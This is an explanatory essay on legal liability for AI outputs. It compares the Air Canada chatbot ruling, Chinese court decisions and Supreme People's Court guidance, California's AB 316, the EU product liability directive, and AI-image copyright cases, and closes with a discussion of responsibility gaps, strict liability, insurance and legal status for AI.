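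Rivers decided the case under the law of negligent misrepresentation. He did not find a contract on the terms the chatbot gave, though people often describe the case as one in which a company had to keep its chatbot's promise. To succeed, a customer must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Moffatt proved all five. Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare, so the result was much the same as if he had enforced the chatbot's answer. Interest and fees brought the total to 812.02 dollars.

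Both decisions denied that the chatbot was a legal person. This helped the company in Hangzhou, because the chatbot then could not make promises on anyone's behalf, but hurt the airline in British Columbia, because it left the airline as the speaker. Something else must therefore explain why the customers got different results.

Both decision-makers asked whether the company had been careful, but the facts differed. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own refund rules, which the airline could easily have checked, while the chatbot Liang used answered a question about a university the company did not run, one of countless subjects a user might raise. Liang had seen warnings that answers might be wrong. Air Canada pointed only to the linked page, and Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Moffatt also had tickets and a refund form to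 show reliance and loss, while Liang had no such evidence.

If Air Canada's chatbot had offered a customer 100,000 dollars if its answer was wrong, Rivers would probably have found it unreasonable to rely on the offer, and a Chinese judge might well hold an airline responsible for what its chatbot tells customers about fares. The Canadian decision is also a limited guide to generative AI, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked.

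### Fault as the rule across China

In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court adopted the Hangzhou judges' starting point for courts nationwide. Under Article 3 of its Opinions, a person or company is liable for harm done with AI only if it was at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. Zhao notes that the Opinions guide courts in applying existing statutes rather than create new law, and that they carry considerable practical authority.

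Judges decide whether someone was at fault by considering how people were using the AI, how autonomous and transparent it is, and how serious and widespread the risk is. They look at what developers and providers did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. For users, they ask how far the person could foresee and control the harm.

Autonomy therefore matters in Chinese liability law, but Article 3 leaves open whether it raises or lowers the developer's liability. A developer can argue that it had less control over a highly autonomous system and so was less to blame for a particular output. The victim can reply that releasing such a system calls for stronger precautions. The victim's argument seems stronger when the developer knew how unpredictable the system was.

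孙 (2026), in *规则转译*, explains that product liability applies to physical products such as self-driving cars because they can injure people directly, while fault liability applies to generative AI because it produces information. Providers of generative AI owe greater care in medicine and finance, but fault liability still applies. To decide whether an AI product is defective, judges consider its capacity to learn by itself and how much control the user had.

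Cars with driver assistance fall between the two. 刘 reports that if a defect in the car and the driver's carelessness together cause harm, the victim can claim against both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. A draft traffic law, which legislators first considered in August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer of an automated car answer for traffic violations that happen while the system is driving.

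The Opinions also adapt a rule for websites that host other people's posts. If a generative AI's output damages a person's reputation or privacy, that person can notify the provider, which becomes liable if it does not promptly act, for example by stopping the output. A user who maliciously prompts the system to produce harmful content is liable too. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) reports that Si Yanli, a senior official of the court, defended the rule by saying that providers cannot foresee every prompt or review every result.

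This is reasonable for providers but harder on victims, since much of the damage to their reputation may be done before they know what to complain about. An existing Civil Code rule partly addresses this problem. Under it, a provider that knew or should have known of an obvious infringement can be liable without notice. 人民法院报 reports that the top court's adjudication committee does not rule out applying this rule to AI companies. Committee members insisted that companies may not take the profit and leave the responsibility to others.

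Judge Li Jian said at a press conference that a company accused of copyright infringement cannot escape liability by arguing that an AI generated the content (新京报, *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, 2026). Li added that responsibility should match the degree of control and the duty of care. California has a similar rule in statute.

### California bars the autonomy defence

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

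The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, so legislators were acting pre-emptively. It cited Air Canada as one that had tried, quoting a news report that the airline had called its chatbot a "separate legal entity", but that phrase was Rivers's summary of an argument the airline had barely explained.

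The new law still requires proof of liability. Business groups had feared that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI behaved, but the final text lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and show that someone else was partly at fault. If an AI agent deleted a customer's files, the company could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. Defendants can therefore use many of the same facts in other defences, and the statute mainly stops them from arguing that the machine itself is to blame. Liang could still have lost under this law, because his case failed on fault and harm.

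American law treats an AI system's autonomy differently in copyright and in liability. The U.S. Copyright Office relies on the system's independence when it tells a user that they did not author most of a picture, but a defendant in California cannot use that independence as a defense against liability for harm. The two positions are consistent because copyright rewards the expression a person contributed, while liability encourages people to be careful about the risks they create.

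### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union has gone further than China towards liability without fault. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products remain under the old rules.

The preamble to the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or through the cloud, and AI providers as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The Hangzhou judges thought a chatbot was a service because it had no fixed standard of quality, but European legislators wanted victims to have the same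 protection whatever technology harmed them.

The directive would not have helped Liang or Moffatt. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, but not for purely financial loss. Privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability under it either, although other laws may cover them.

It is also uncertain how the directive applies to harmful answers. According to the preamble, software is a product but information is not, so a reader cannot claim under the directive for a mistake in an e-book. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, the user could argue that the software was defective, and the company could argue that information caused the harm. The user has the better argument, because the program generated the answer and did not merely store it, but courts have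 not yet decided the point.

### One picture of Ultraman

Suppose Maya types "Ultraman beside a lighthouse" into an image generator. Ultraman is a giant hero from Japanese television, and Maya does not have permission from the character's owner. Ultraman is easy to recognise in the picture, and she prints it on mugs and sells them.

In China, Maya would probably hold no copyright in the picture, because courts have recently expected more than a short prompt. In *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing Internet Court credited Li with the portrait because of a longer process of designing, adjusting and choosing. Even if Maya had done all that, her copyright would cover only what she added and would not allow her to infringe the rights in Ultraman.

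Selling the mugs would make her liable. Whether the company behind the generator is liable too depends on what it did, as three cases described by Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, show:

| Case | What happened | Who was liable |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraman, Guangzhou Internet Court, February 2024 | Users who typed "Ultraman" could get pictures of the character | The platform, for infringing the rights of reproduction and adaptation; 10,000 yuan |
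| Ultraman, Hangzhou Internet Court, September 2024, upheld in December | Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained small add-on models on them and shared the models | The platform, for contributing to infringement that it should have known about; 30,000 yuan |
| Medusa, a court in Shanghai, November 2025 | A user trained and published an add-on model of an animated character | The user, for direct infringement; the platform had taken reasonable care |

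Maya's request resembles the one in the Guangzhou case, so the company might have to pay damages and block such pictures. The Shanghai case suggests that good precautions can protect a platform, at least when a user has supplied the infringing material. Under the Opinions, judges should now weigh the type of service, the source of the training data, each party's role in the infringement, the precautions taken and the profits made (人民法院报).

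In the United States, Maya would probably own nothing either, because the Copyright Office does not regard writing such a prompt as authorship. She would still be liable for the mugs unless she had a defence such as fair use. Infringement does not require intent or carelessness, although a court can reduce the damages if the infringement was innocent. The company's position is less clear, because judges ask whether the company or its user made the copy, and whether the company encouraged infringement enough to be liable for it. Disney and Universal raised these questions in June 2025, when they sued Midjourney over pictures of their characters.

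Someone can therefore be liable for a picture that nobody owns as an AI output. The lack of copyright in Maya's additions also wouldn't allow others to copy the picture, since Ultraman would still be in it.

In *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, Jiang and Wu argue that the Guangzhou judges should first have decided whether the generated pictures could have copyright. Judges usually don't need to decide this, because an unauthorised photocopy infringes copyright even though nobody holds a copyright in the photocopy itself. The question can matter for some defences, as it did for the free-adaptation defence in the Düsseldorf case about the diving dog.

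Credit and blame overlap because control is evidence for both. If Li's careful prompts had produced a recognisable and insulting picture of a real woman, the records that proved authorship would have helped her prove fault. But copyright depends on control over expression, while liability depends on control over risk. A company that did not know what Maya would ask for cannot claim to have composed her picture, but it can easily block the word "Ultraman".

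### What if nobody is at fault?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for a problem with machines that learn. We blame people for what they could foresee and control. A learning machine can act in ways that its makers did not foresee and its users cannot control, so neither seems blameworthy, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Nor can the machine compensate anybody if it cannot own property.

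Some legal scholars think this already strains the rules on medical mistakes. 刘瑞爽 (2025) accepts that the usual rules work while a doctor directs the treatment, but argues that they could leave patients at a disadvantage once a highly autonomous AI changes the chain of causation. The article therefore proposes compliance duties for operators and a standard for what a reasonable AI would do.

The fact that a mistake was unforeseeable does not by itself clear the developer, because someone who releases a system may be unable to predict a particular mistake and still know that it will make mistakes. The Hangzhou judges reasoned this way when they required warnings and technical safeguards against errors that no one could list in advance. 周 (2026), in *人工智能时代的过失犯论*, applies a similar idea to criminal negligence, arguing that foresight of AI harm need not be specific, though a vague unease is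 not enough. On this view, the main question is whether the designers built in reasonable measures to control the risk.

Under fault-based law, people harmed by an AI's output go uncompensated if everyone involved took reasonable care. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University accepts this in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), saying that there is no liability without fault and that this protects innovation. Some accident victims have always gone uncompensated for the same reason, and AI may make such cases more common, but legislators can change who bears the loss.

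Some apparent gaps are problems of proof. A company may have been careless, but the records that would show it are on the company's computers. Under the Opinions, judges can accept a victim's claim about such evidence if the company withholds it without good reason. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, defends fault liability partly because disclosure rules can ease the victim's burden of proof. Disclosure cannot help the victim, though, when the records show that the company was careful.

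**Strict liability** would make the company pay even when it is not at fault. The EU directive's preamble calls liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. The company earns money from the system, can spread the cost across its customers and is best placed to make the system safer. But a provider of a general-purpose chatbot might face claims over millions of answers on subjects it never chose, and might respond by refusing to answer useful questions about health or law. That objection is strongest for small financial losses and weakest for physical injuries, and the directive's coverage roughly follows that distinction. Strict liability also determines only who pays, not who deserves blame, so it cannot justify a prison sentence.

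Insurance makes it more likely that there will be money to compensate victims. Insurers need to predict only roughly how many accidents there will be, as they do for cars. AI is harder to insure because there is little accident history, and because one fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of people at once. Ordinary liability insurance also pays only when the insured person is liable, so covering accidents where no one is at fault would require strict liability or a separate compensation fund.

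**A limited legal status for AI** would let victims claim against the system itself. The European Parliament suggested something similar in 2017 but later reversed its position. Kalantry's objection still applies, because the system might have too little money to pay victims. A law that can force a company to fund the system adequately can usually make the company pay directly. The status might help when nobody can find an AI agent's operator, because the victim would at least have something to sue, but an operator who releases an agent anonymously is unlikely to have given it enough money to pay.
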